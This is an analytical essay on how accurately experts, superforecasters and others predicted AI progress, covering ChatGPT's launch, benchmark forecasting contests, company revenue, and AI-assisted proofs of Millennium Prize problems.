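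Schaeffer and colleagues were right that many of the best-known jumps came largely from how tasks were scored, but abilities are still hard to forecast. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them. On the others, it was noisy, showed no trend, jumped, or sometimes got worse as models improved. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of task performance as a challenge. Forecasting was much harder in early 2020, because there were no public results from models anywhere near GPT-3's size and few people had thought to measure partial success.

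### What people could already use before ChatGPT

OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to selected developers in 2020 and dropped the waiting list in November 2021. The original model was awkward to use because it continued text instead of following instructions. Someone who typed a question might get back a list of similar questions.

OpenAI largely fixed this with InstructGPT, which it made the default for developers in January 2022. People wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's answers, and OpenAI trained the model to produce answers that people would rank highly. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The company then released improved models that it later called GPT-3.5. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it said it had made it by further training a GPT-3.5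 model that had finished its main training in early 2022.

Google also had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, which it presented in May 2021 and described in a paper in January 2022. That June, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine told the *Washington Post* that he believed LaMDA was sentient, and newspapers around the world covered the story. In August, Google began letting small groups try a restricted version. By the autumn of 2022, anyone following the field could have known that chatbots were fluent, that training on human preferences made them much more useful, and that the public found them fascinating.

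### Why the launch surprised OpenAI and Google

Before ChatGPT launched, OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT had passed a million users after five days. The employees had all of OpenAI's private information about the model when they bet, so that information would not have helped an outsider much.

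OpenAI's researchers told *MIT Technology Review* in March 2023 that they were puzzled by the reaction to ChatGPT. Jan Leike, who worked on the training method, said that it was not fundamentally more capable than earlier models and that similar models had been available to developers for almost a year. John Schulman, another of its creators, had expected it to gain a following, but not to become so popular with the general public.

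The main change was access. ChatGPT was free, needed no programming, and let people correct it or ask follow-up questions in ordinary language. Ganguli and colleagues had pointed out in February 2022 that even a model's developers may not know about an ability until someone tries the right prompt. A million people trying their own homework, emails and computer code quickly found many uses and posted the results online. OpenAI's staff had used such models every day and may have forgotten how impressive they would look to new users.

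Google was surprised in the second sense defined at the start, because it had not prepared. The *New York Times* reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red" and moved teams onto AI products. Executives told staff that month that Google had similar technology but more to lose than a small company if a chatbot gave people false information. That concern was reasonable, but Google had no product ready in case many people chose to use an unreliable chatbot anyway. It announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented one for its search engine Bing. Bard made a factual error about a space telescope in its first advertisement, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day.

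### Were researchers surprised by the ability too?

Ajeya Cotra reviewed the evidence in *Language models surprised us* (Planned Obsolescence, 2023), with help from the journalist Kelsey Piper, and concluded that language models had surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. Forecasting contests on language benchmarks supported the same conclusion, but her survey evidence is more informative about what researchers expected from systems like ChatGPT.

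In 2016 and again in mid-2022, the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. The 2016 forecasts were reasonably good overall, but AI progressed faster than the researchers expected in language and programming, and more slowly in games and robotics. For example, they expected AI to write simple sorting programs in about 2026, and it did so in 2021. In the 2022 survey, researchers thought it would take years for AI to write a school history essay or answer easily searchable questions better than an expert. Cotra judged that ChatGPT and GPT-4, the stronger model OpenAI released in March 2023, did these things within months.

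This is good evidence that many researchers underestimated language models, but part of their error was about what models could already do. The model behind ChatGPT had finished its main training before the 2022 survey began, and developers could already use closely related models. A researcher who said that a passable school essay was years away may not have tried one of these models recently. Cotra's review doesn't separate this mistake from failing to predict GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet shown to the public.

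Planned Obsolescence also quotes two prominent scientists. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, told the US Senate that he and many others were surprised by the "giant leap" of systems like ChatGPT. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had once thought anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away, said the progress had caught him completely off guard. Both accounts are from memory, but hindsight bias usually makes people think they saw something coming, so admissions of surprise are more believable than claims of foresight. The two accounts don't show how common the surprise was, since researchers who weren't surprised had less reason to say so.

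### How much could people have foreseen?

Public evidence before GPT-3 showed that larger models would predict text better, and GPT-2 suggested that they would also do more tasks without special training. The drop in loss was predictable, but how much more GPT-3 would be able to do mostly wasn't, and nobody could have listed the particular tasks with any confidence. The timing depended on when a company would pay for a much larger model. By early 2020 that looked likely to happen soon, because the largest models had grown from 1.5 billion to 17 billion parameters in about a year and OpenAI had just published a reason to go further. Researchers who dismissed scaling altogether had discounted good evidence, which isn't true of those who only failed to foresee a specific ability such as three-digit addition.

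A product like ChatGPT was easy to foresee, since Google had demonstrated one 18 months earlier and OpenAI was selling most of the technology. Outsiders had no good way to guess the month of its release, because OpenAI could have launched it at almost any point in 2022. The real surprise was the size of the response. The Lemoine story suggested that chatbots could capture public attention, but it gave no reason to expect a million users in five days, and the people who knew the product best were wrong by at least a factor of ten. Google's failure to prepare for a rival's chatbot is easier to criticise, because it could have done so without knowing when one would arrive or how popular it would be.

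## How wrong were recorded forecasts of AI progress?

Few people who say that AI surprised them had written down what they expected. But since 2021, several groups have collected numerical forecasts with deadlines, and enough deadlines have passed to show the size and direction of the errors. Most forecasts of language models' test scores were too low, and so were most forecasts of AI companies' revenue. Forecasts of some other things, such as public worry about AI, were too high.

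### Two years of contests on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for a contest on Hypermind, a site where forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. He asked forecasters to predict the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH, which his research group had built, consists of problems from school mathematics competitions. MMLU is a multiple-choice test on subjects from secondary-school to professional level. The other two test vision, one with small images altered to fool the system and the other with short videos of people doing things.

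| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome | Inside the forecasters' 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No, far above it |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No, above it |
| Altered images (CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes, towards the bottom |
| Videos (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes, towards the top |

If the forecasters had been well calibrated and the four outcomes independent, two or more would have fallen outside the 90% ranges only about one time in 20. The most extreme result was on MATH, where forecasters had expected a score of about 52% in June 2025 and AI reached it roughly three years early.

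That miss depended on the timing of one release. Google released Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, on the day the forecasts came due, and the record before it was about 7%. A day earlier, the same forecast would have been nearly six points too high. The forecasters' worst mistake was therefore giving such a narrow range. Hardly anyone had tried to get a good score on MATH by August 2021, and scores on other benchmarks had risen quickly once people tried. The best score on LAMBADA, the missing-word test, went from 7% to 49% within a year of its release. A reader of Steinhardt's results suggested this comparison afterwards, but the forecasters could have made it beforehand.

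The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the average payout was about $20 per question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range they could enter. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which worked without that limit. Even this group thought there was around a 75% chance that AI would score below 50.3% in 2026, four years later. Steinhardt had found the Hypermind forecast for 2025 surprisingly high. He suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done worse than the contestants, but they had recorded no forecasts to check this against.

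Some forecasts were more accurate in the second year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, with his reasons. The best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, both near the middle of his forecasts (the 41st and 66th percentiles). The Metaculus crowd's forecasts were slightly better than his. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU score again fell far outside their range.

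The Hypermind forecasters could have avoided their MMLU error. Before the forecasts closed, Steinhardt pointed out that their median of 72.5% was too low, because he expected 74.2% just from combining two methods that other researchers had already published. He based his own forecasts partly on a list of possible improvements and estimates of how much each would add. The list was mostly right, but he forgot that larger models would also train on more data.

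Some of the relevant evidence was private. One contestant did not answer the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months before it became public.

### The 2022 tournament

The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for Olympiad gold comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts on their own and then tried to change one another's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute has also scored their forecasts on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of questions about long passages. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the scores AI systems later achieved, with the surprise in bits.

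| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Surprise | Domain experts | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 3.4 bits | 21.4% | 2.2 bits |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 3.8 bits | 25% | 2.0 bits |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 2.3 bits | 43.5% | 1.2 bits |

The experts did better on all three questions. With the Olympiad question included, they were six bits ahead. The four questions weren't independent, but if they had been, that lead would be a factor of about 65.

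Some of the experts' lead may have come from following the news. In the first round, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. Minerva reached 50% at about the time they were answering. They raised their forecasts in the final round, and one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress. The public evidence was very clear by then, but their final forecasts were still too low.

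Climate technology helps explain why the experts' lead on AI did not carry over to all 38 resolved questions, on which the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.60 million tonnes that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

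Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. We can learn little about AI from that result because many of the 38 questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly, whereas a forecast of no change on MATH would have been badly wrong.

### A group that expected fast progress

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers to forecast what would happen in 2025. The 421 respondents came mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X, and they were not a representative sample of AI researchers or the public. According to Epoch AI, half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such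 as human extinction.

| Measure | Value at the start | Median forecast for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
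| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. Some reasoned that AI companies were working hard to raise this score, and others that benchmark scores usually approach the maximum quickly once the best systems pass 50%. Both arguments were sensible, and Epoch AI couldn't fully explain why the forecasts were too high, especially since 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model.

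Belief in fast progress does not seem to fully explain why these forecasters did well. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher forecasts than the others but were slightly less accurate. The comparison is only partial, because 90% of the group expected such machines by 2040, leaving few real sceptics to compare them with.

The survey's timing probably mattered too. Around the time people were answering, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score from 55% to about 72%. The organisers updated the reference figures a few weeks after launch, so many respondents were extrapolating from a jump that had already happened. Steinhardt's second-year forecasts had the same advantage because they came after Minerva. The one-year forecasts also covered a much shorter period than the tournament's. Selection probably helped,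 but we can't tell from the survey by how much.

Selection didn't prevent the revenue forecast from being too low by almost a factor of two. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure. The organisers put the three companies' combined yearly revenue rate at $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but by December OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would give about $22 billion if applied to $6.4 billion. On that reading, the old figure accounts for nearly half of the error in proportional terms. Epoch AI assumed at most threefold growth, because many respondents had written that they were extrapolating two- or threefold growth, and got $19.2 billion. On either calculation, revenue grew faster than even this group expected.

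### AI 2027's own grades

In April 2025, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened and estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. It rose to 74.5%, a gain less than a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June.

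The overall grade depends on how one combines such results. The mean across individual predictions is 75% and the median is 84%, but seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, so the project averaged by category instead. This was fair, and it lowered the project's grade. Time horizons are harder to grade because the chart published with the scenario contained an error. Progress ran at 104% of the pace in the project's model but only 66% of the pace shown on the chart.

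By October 2026 the project put the overall pace at 70–90%. Some of this increase came from dropping expired predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, rather than from faster progress.

A scenario also differs from a median forecast. AI 2027 presented the single path its writers considered most likely, but some of them thought the main events would probably come later. Eli Lifland, one of them, had a median of 2030 for an AI that could outperform human programmers, while their model gave December 2028. Progress somewhat behind the scenario is therefore roughly what Lifland's median implied.

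### What a panel of experts expected in late 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public over three years. LEAP's forecasts are useful here because its panelists were not chosen for believing in rapid progress, and many answered after the surprises of 2022 to 2025.

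In late 2025, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* forecast that AI would score 14% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, five years ahead of the forecast. A reader pointed out that this section had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five and the best earlier models one each. The result beat the 2026 forecast by only three problems, which is weak evidence on its own, but the error is in the same direction as the earlier misses.

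In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the year-end record for METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's median forecast and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

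The forecasts for later years were more cautious still. The median expert gave even odds that AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April 2026 would pass eight hours around September 2027. Both groups therefore expected progress to slow. Superforecasters gave the earlier date, although in 2022 they had forecast slower AI progress than the experts. Since mid-2025, they had also raised their expectations of AI's effect on society by about twice as much as the experts had.

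### Todd's comparison

Benjamin Todd, who writes a newsletter on advanced AI and belongs to the LEAP panel, made the widest comparison of recent forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress most, and that AI experts had done better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that the advances they predicted in six months usually took six to 18.

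Some of the forecasts Todd scores are his own. He argued in a March 2025 article that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility, so he has an interest in showing that sceptics were wrong. But he was fairly hard on himself, judging that about three of the article's informal predictions were on track and three or four were too slow. Of the five formal forecasts he scored, three were inside his stated ranges and two were much too low. In one of those two, he expected AI to score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, but he reports that it had reached 53% a year earlier. That score is higher than the panel's figure for GPT-5.2, perhaps because the test's questions change over time.

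He did better on the 80% time horizon, forecasting six hours by the end of 2026, with a range of about five to nine. His forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' yearly revenue rate may turn out too high. Like most forecasters, he expected AI to have little visible effect on employment or economic output by now, and they appear to have been right.

The timing of Todd's comparison favours his conclusion that almost everyone expected slower progress than occurred. Many of the forecasts he scored were for the end of 2026, and he wrote in October. If AI reaches 3 hours in May, we know at once that a forecast of 3 hours by December was too low, but we have to wait until December to learn that a forecast of 20 hours was too high. Any review before the deadline will therefore find underestimates first. This can't explain LiveCodeBench Pro, where AI passed several forecasts a year or more early,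 but it is a reason to wait before accepting Todd's conclusion.

His claim about company leaders is also less secure than his claims about the panel, because leaders rarely give probabilities or define exactly what would count as success. Whoever scores their forecasts therefore has a lot of freedom.

### Revenue kept beating the forecasts

Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The two companies passed that by July. Even AI 2027 predicted annualized revenue of only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

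*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) explains that people had expected revenue growth to slow because companies usually run out of easy improvements and new customers as they get larger. The combined revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. By August 2026 it had grown another 3.5-fold, from $30 billion to $105 billion. The superforecasters' $90 billion implies a tripling in 2026, so they expected growth to slow only to its 2024 pace.

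These revenue figures are less exact than benchmark scores. Axios (2026) reported an estimate of about $120 billion in July, higher than You and Bye's figure for August. When customers buy access through a cloud provider, OpenAI counts only its own share while Anthropic counts the full price, which inflates Anthropic's figure by comparison. A revenue rate also extrapolates recent sales to a full year, so it can be well above what a company earned in the past twelve months. These problems probably don't explain the forecast errors, because forecasters were predicting the same kind of figure and the errors were large.

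You and Bye think coding agents, AI systems that write and test software largely by themselves, may have become widely useful in late 2025. If so, the growth in 2026 could be a one-off, like the burst that followed ChatGPT.

### Did progress speed up after 2024?

If progress sped up, forecasters could have extrapolated correctly and still been wrong. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for such a speed-up using four measures of ability. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early results, from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity, and checked how well each curve predicted later results, mainly over the following six months.

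On three of the four measures, a single straight line fit poorly. The best fit used two lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. One of the three was the METR time horizon on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means a constant doubling time.

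The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI puts progress at 14 points a year for the best reasoning models and 6 for other models. At 6 points a year, the 20-point gain would have taken about 40 months instead of 14.

The acceleration may not be general. The three measures that showed it mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Developers can therefore train models in these fields with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The fourth measure used unusual machine-learning problems and allowed only five attempts and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but it had only a year of data from before reasoning models.

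The cause of the speed-up is also less certain than the speed-up itself. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that progress on its index sped up by 90% from April 2024, and progress on METR's time horizon by 40% from October. OpenAI released its first reasoning models only in September, so they can't be the whole explanation if the April date is right.

### A biased method or a change of trend?

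A change of trend in 2024 can't explain why Steinhardt's contestants were badly wrong in 2022. An even earlier set of forecasts, which the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, shows a similar pattern. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found no overall bias across those 69, but forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers.

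General pessimism about AI doesn't explain this record either. It would have made forecasts too low on everything, but those for computing power, robustness to altered images and SWE-bench Verified were not too low. The 2016 AI Impacts survey is another counterexample, because its forecasts were about right overall, as Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* also concluded.

People repeatedly underestimated how quickly a low benchmark score can rise. Todd lists this among his own mistakes. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of two points, when it is closer in size to a rise from 10% to 20%. Comparing scores by ratio works only when they are low, since a score of 60% can't double, and the odds of a correct answer are a better guide. Doubling the odds takes a system from 2% to about 4%, from 10% to 18%, from 50% to 67%, and from 90% to 95%. If the odds grow at a steady rate, the percentage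 score rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Forecasts extrapolated in percentage points will therefore be too low early on and too high near the end, which matches the underestimate on MATH and the overestimate on SWE-bench. This doesn't explain the error on MMLU, where scores were already in the middle of the range in 2021.

A change of trend better explains the errors in forecasts made in early 2025. Todd says he often chose numbers halfway between the old trend and the faster one because he couldn't tell whether the faster one would last. That was reasonable with only a few months of data. By the end of 2025 he had switched to the faster trend, and he says his forecasts then improved.

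The LEAP panel had less excuse in the spring of 2026, because Epoch AI had by then published evidence of a faster pace. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours between 20 April and the end of December requires one doubling about every seven months, which is almost exactly METR's original estimate. The panel's medians don't show how individual members reasoned, and some may have expected a slowdown.

Forecasters can also go wrong by switching to a new trend at the first sign of one. Epoch AI found weak evidence in its data on AI companies that Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed in July 2025 to sevenfold a year. If that growth rate had continued, Anthropic's revenue would have caught up with OpenAI's in December 2026. Instead, Anthropic's reported revenue rate rose about sevenfold in the first seven months of 2026. It was well above OpenAI's by the end of July, so ignoring the apparent slowdown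 would have produced a better forecast.

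## Why did so few people expect AI to solve famous mathematical problems?

Most of the forecasts in the previous section underestimated progress by months or a few years, but forecasts about mathematical research underestimated it by decades. In December 2024, a survey asked over 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven in September 2026, 21 months after the survey. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with the company's model Claude.

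### What the two proofs show

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0

where u is the velocity at each point, ν the viscosity (internal friction), p the pressure divided by the density, and f any outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up what causes it. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or whether the speed somewhere can grow without limit in a finite time.

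OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an example in which a fluid's speed grows without limit. The fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force acts on it. A vortex forms, then shrinks, stretches and spins ever faster, while the total energy stays finite. The other terms of the equation become enormous but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth. The official problem description allows such a force and lists four statements, any of which would settle the prize. OpenAI proved statements C and D, that flows can break down, rather than A and B, that they stay smooth. Real fluids consist of molecules, so the result has no immediate practical consequences.

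The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the Riemann zeta function to complex numbers, where it equals zero at the negative even numbers and at infinitely many other points. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the conjecture, if true, gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

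The mathematician, Levent Alpöge, released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct a day later. Volunteers confirmed that the final theorem was exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and they ran the proof through several independent checkers, two of which have been proved never to accept an invalid proof.

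People did more of the work on the Riemann hypothesis than on Navier–Stokes. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, stresses that Alpöge guided Claude for months (Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*). OpenAI's staff picked the problems, moved agents between them and passed useful ideas between groups of agents, but the agents found the Navier–Stokes argument in 88 hours.

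### What forecasters had said

Some forecasters were much less pessimistic than the surveyed researchers. By late 2024, the 225 people who had answered Metaculus' *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI*, which had no deadline, put the chance at 40%. A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), required the AI to work alone and a journal to publish the proof. In August and September 2025, the expert panel discussed in the previous section answered a looser question, about AI solving such a problem or substantially assisting. LEAP (2025) summarises the experts' answers, and Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives those of Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the panel.

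| Forecaster | When | Forecast for a Millennium problem |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers | December 2024 | Median about 2054 |
| Metaculus, stricter question (14 people) | January 2025 | Median December 2033 |
| LEAP experts | August–September 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Dan Mayland | 2025 | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030, 80% by 2040 |
| Metaculus, stricter question (17 people) | June 2026 | Median December 2035 |

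Mayland's 2% will probably turn out to be right, although it looks like the worst forecast in the table after the survey's. He had read the prize rules, under which the Clay Institute recognises a solution only after a qualifying outlet has published it, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. A proof from September 2026 can't meet those conditions before September 2028. His 40% for 2030 better indicates what he thought AI could do, and it was twice the panel's median. As he suggested, some of the other panelists may have given low probabilities because of the same rules. But the rules do little to justify a median of 2054, since a two-year delay hardly matters over three decades.

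Between January 2025 and June 2026, the Metaculus median moved two years further into the future, while AI was getting much better at mathematics. There were so few forecasters that one or two could have caused this, so the shift doesn't deserve much weight.

### The signals in order

In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. It was a specialised system that wrote its proofs in formal code.

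The second signal came in the month of the survey, when OpenAI's o3 raised the best score on the FrontierMath benchmark from 2% to about 24%. FrontierMath consists of hundreds of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days, and its designers made the answers very hard to guess. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, o3's score was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 that people had made before hearing about o3. Many of the surveyed researchers had probably not heard about it either when they answered.

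In July 2025, an OpenAI model reached gold medal level at the International Math Olympiad. According to OpenAI's announcement, the model worked under exam conditions, without tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language (reproduced in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Epoch AI had good reasons to say that the medal revealed little about how difficult a problem AI could solve, but the method was informative too. OpenAI said it hadn't used a narrow method built for the task, so the same approach might work on other kinds of mathematics.

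FrontierMath scores reached about 41% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. Traders in a play-money market, *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*, did expect something like this. In July 2025 they gave AI a 16% chance of first reaching 80% in 2025 and a 41% chance of first reaching it in 2026.

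These were all problems to which someone already knew the answer. The first open problems solved with AI were small. Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, lists January 2026 proofs of several open Erdős problems, which people and AI produced together. Paul Erdős left hundreds of such problems, some famous and some that hardly anyone had tried. In May, The Washington Post reports, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture. In July Claude settled the Jacobian conjecture, a question about when polynomial formulas can be run backwards. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) described the unease that followed. In August Anthropic said it had asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it found a new partial result about the zeros of the zeta function.

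Anyone following the field in August 2026 could see AI solving more important problems every couple of months, but the survey respondents had seen only the Olympiad silver medal and perhaps o3.

### Why it helped that a computer can check the answer

To use reinforcement learning, developers need to know which of a model's answers are correct. In most subjects, a person has to decide, which is slow and expensive. In mathematics, a computer can often do it. If a problem has a definite numerical answer, a program compares the model's answer with the right one. If the model writes a proof in Lean, Lean's checker accepts or rejects it.

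Suppose a model can prove some theorem in one attempt out of 1,000. That success rate is almost useless if an expert has to read every attempt. With an automatic checker, the developer can run and check 10,000 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that they all fail is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%. The developer can then train the model on the attempts that worked, which makes it more likely to succeed next time, and move on to harder theorems. AlphaGo had a similar advantage, because the rules of Go determine who has won.

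Checking also makes long arguments possible. If each step of a proof is 99% likely to be right, a 1,000-step proof has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being entirely right. When checking shows which step failed, a system can repair that step and continue. Without this kind of checking, nobody could have trusted 17 million lines of proof.

Outsiders can't tell how much of the progress came from formal checking. OpenAI's agents wrote their Navier–Stokes proof as an ordinary mathematical argument, and another model then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean and verify it. When OpenAI released hundreds more results in October 2026, Marcus (2026) complained in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the company had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate. The role of formal checking is clearer in the Riemann proof, which relied heavily on Lean and on mathlib,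 a library of over two million lines of checked mathematics that people had built over many years.

People could already see in 2024 that mathematics had an advantage because its answers can be checked. Marcus says he predicted that year that methods based on verification would help mathematics more than other fields. He was right, but someone could predict that without knowing how fast AI would improve at mathematics.

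### Who came closer

Yudkowsky's 16% for Olympiad gold was better than Christiano's 8%, but both men thought gold unlikely, and neither forecast was about research. Christiano also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the contest's hardest problem in any year from 2022 to 2025, and neither of the AIs that won gold in 2025 solved that year's. He noted that investment in theorem proving had been low. Investment in Go programs was also low before 2014, and slow progress in a neglected field is weak evidence of how fast it will advance once large companies take an interest.

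One commenter on Christiano's post believed that most people in deep learning would give a probability even higher than 16%. The commenter was probably wrong, since the experts in the 2022 tournament gave 8.6%. Even at OpenAI, Alexander Wei, who announced the gold medal, had thought it "really unlikely in 2025" when a colleague asked him in his first week there, as he recalls in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*.

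On research mathematics, Todd gives most credit to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. In July 2025, Schmidt said on the podcast Moonshots (2025) that AI would produce world-class mathematicians within one to two years, which he presented as the consensus in San Francisco. According to Todd, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". The Navier–Stokes proof appeared 14 months after the podcast, so Schmidt was right about the timing. But he named no specific problem, and "world-class mathematicians" could have described several outcomes. He made many other forecasts in the same conversation, including "digital super intelligence" within ten years, which nobody can judge yet.

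Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was more specific. Mayland recalls him saying at the beginning of 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, which would have meant the middle of 2026. Later press reports suggested that the problem was Navier–Stokes. Hassabis had the date nearly right and the problem probably right, although a rival company got there first. Mayland wasn't sure whether the statement was serious or hyperbole, but it influenced his forecast more than anything else, and he was surprised that other panelists hadn't given it more weight. People repeated the mistake they had made with AlphaGo by discounting what DeepMind said because it had an interest in saying it, and forgetting that it also knew more than they did.

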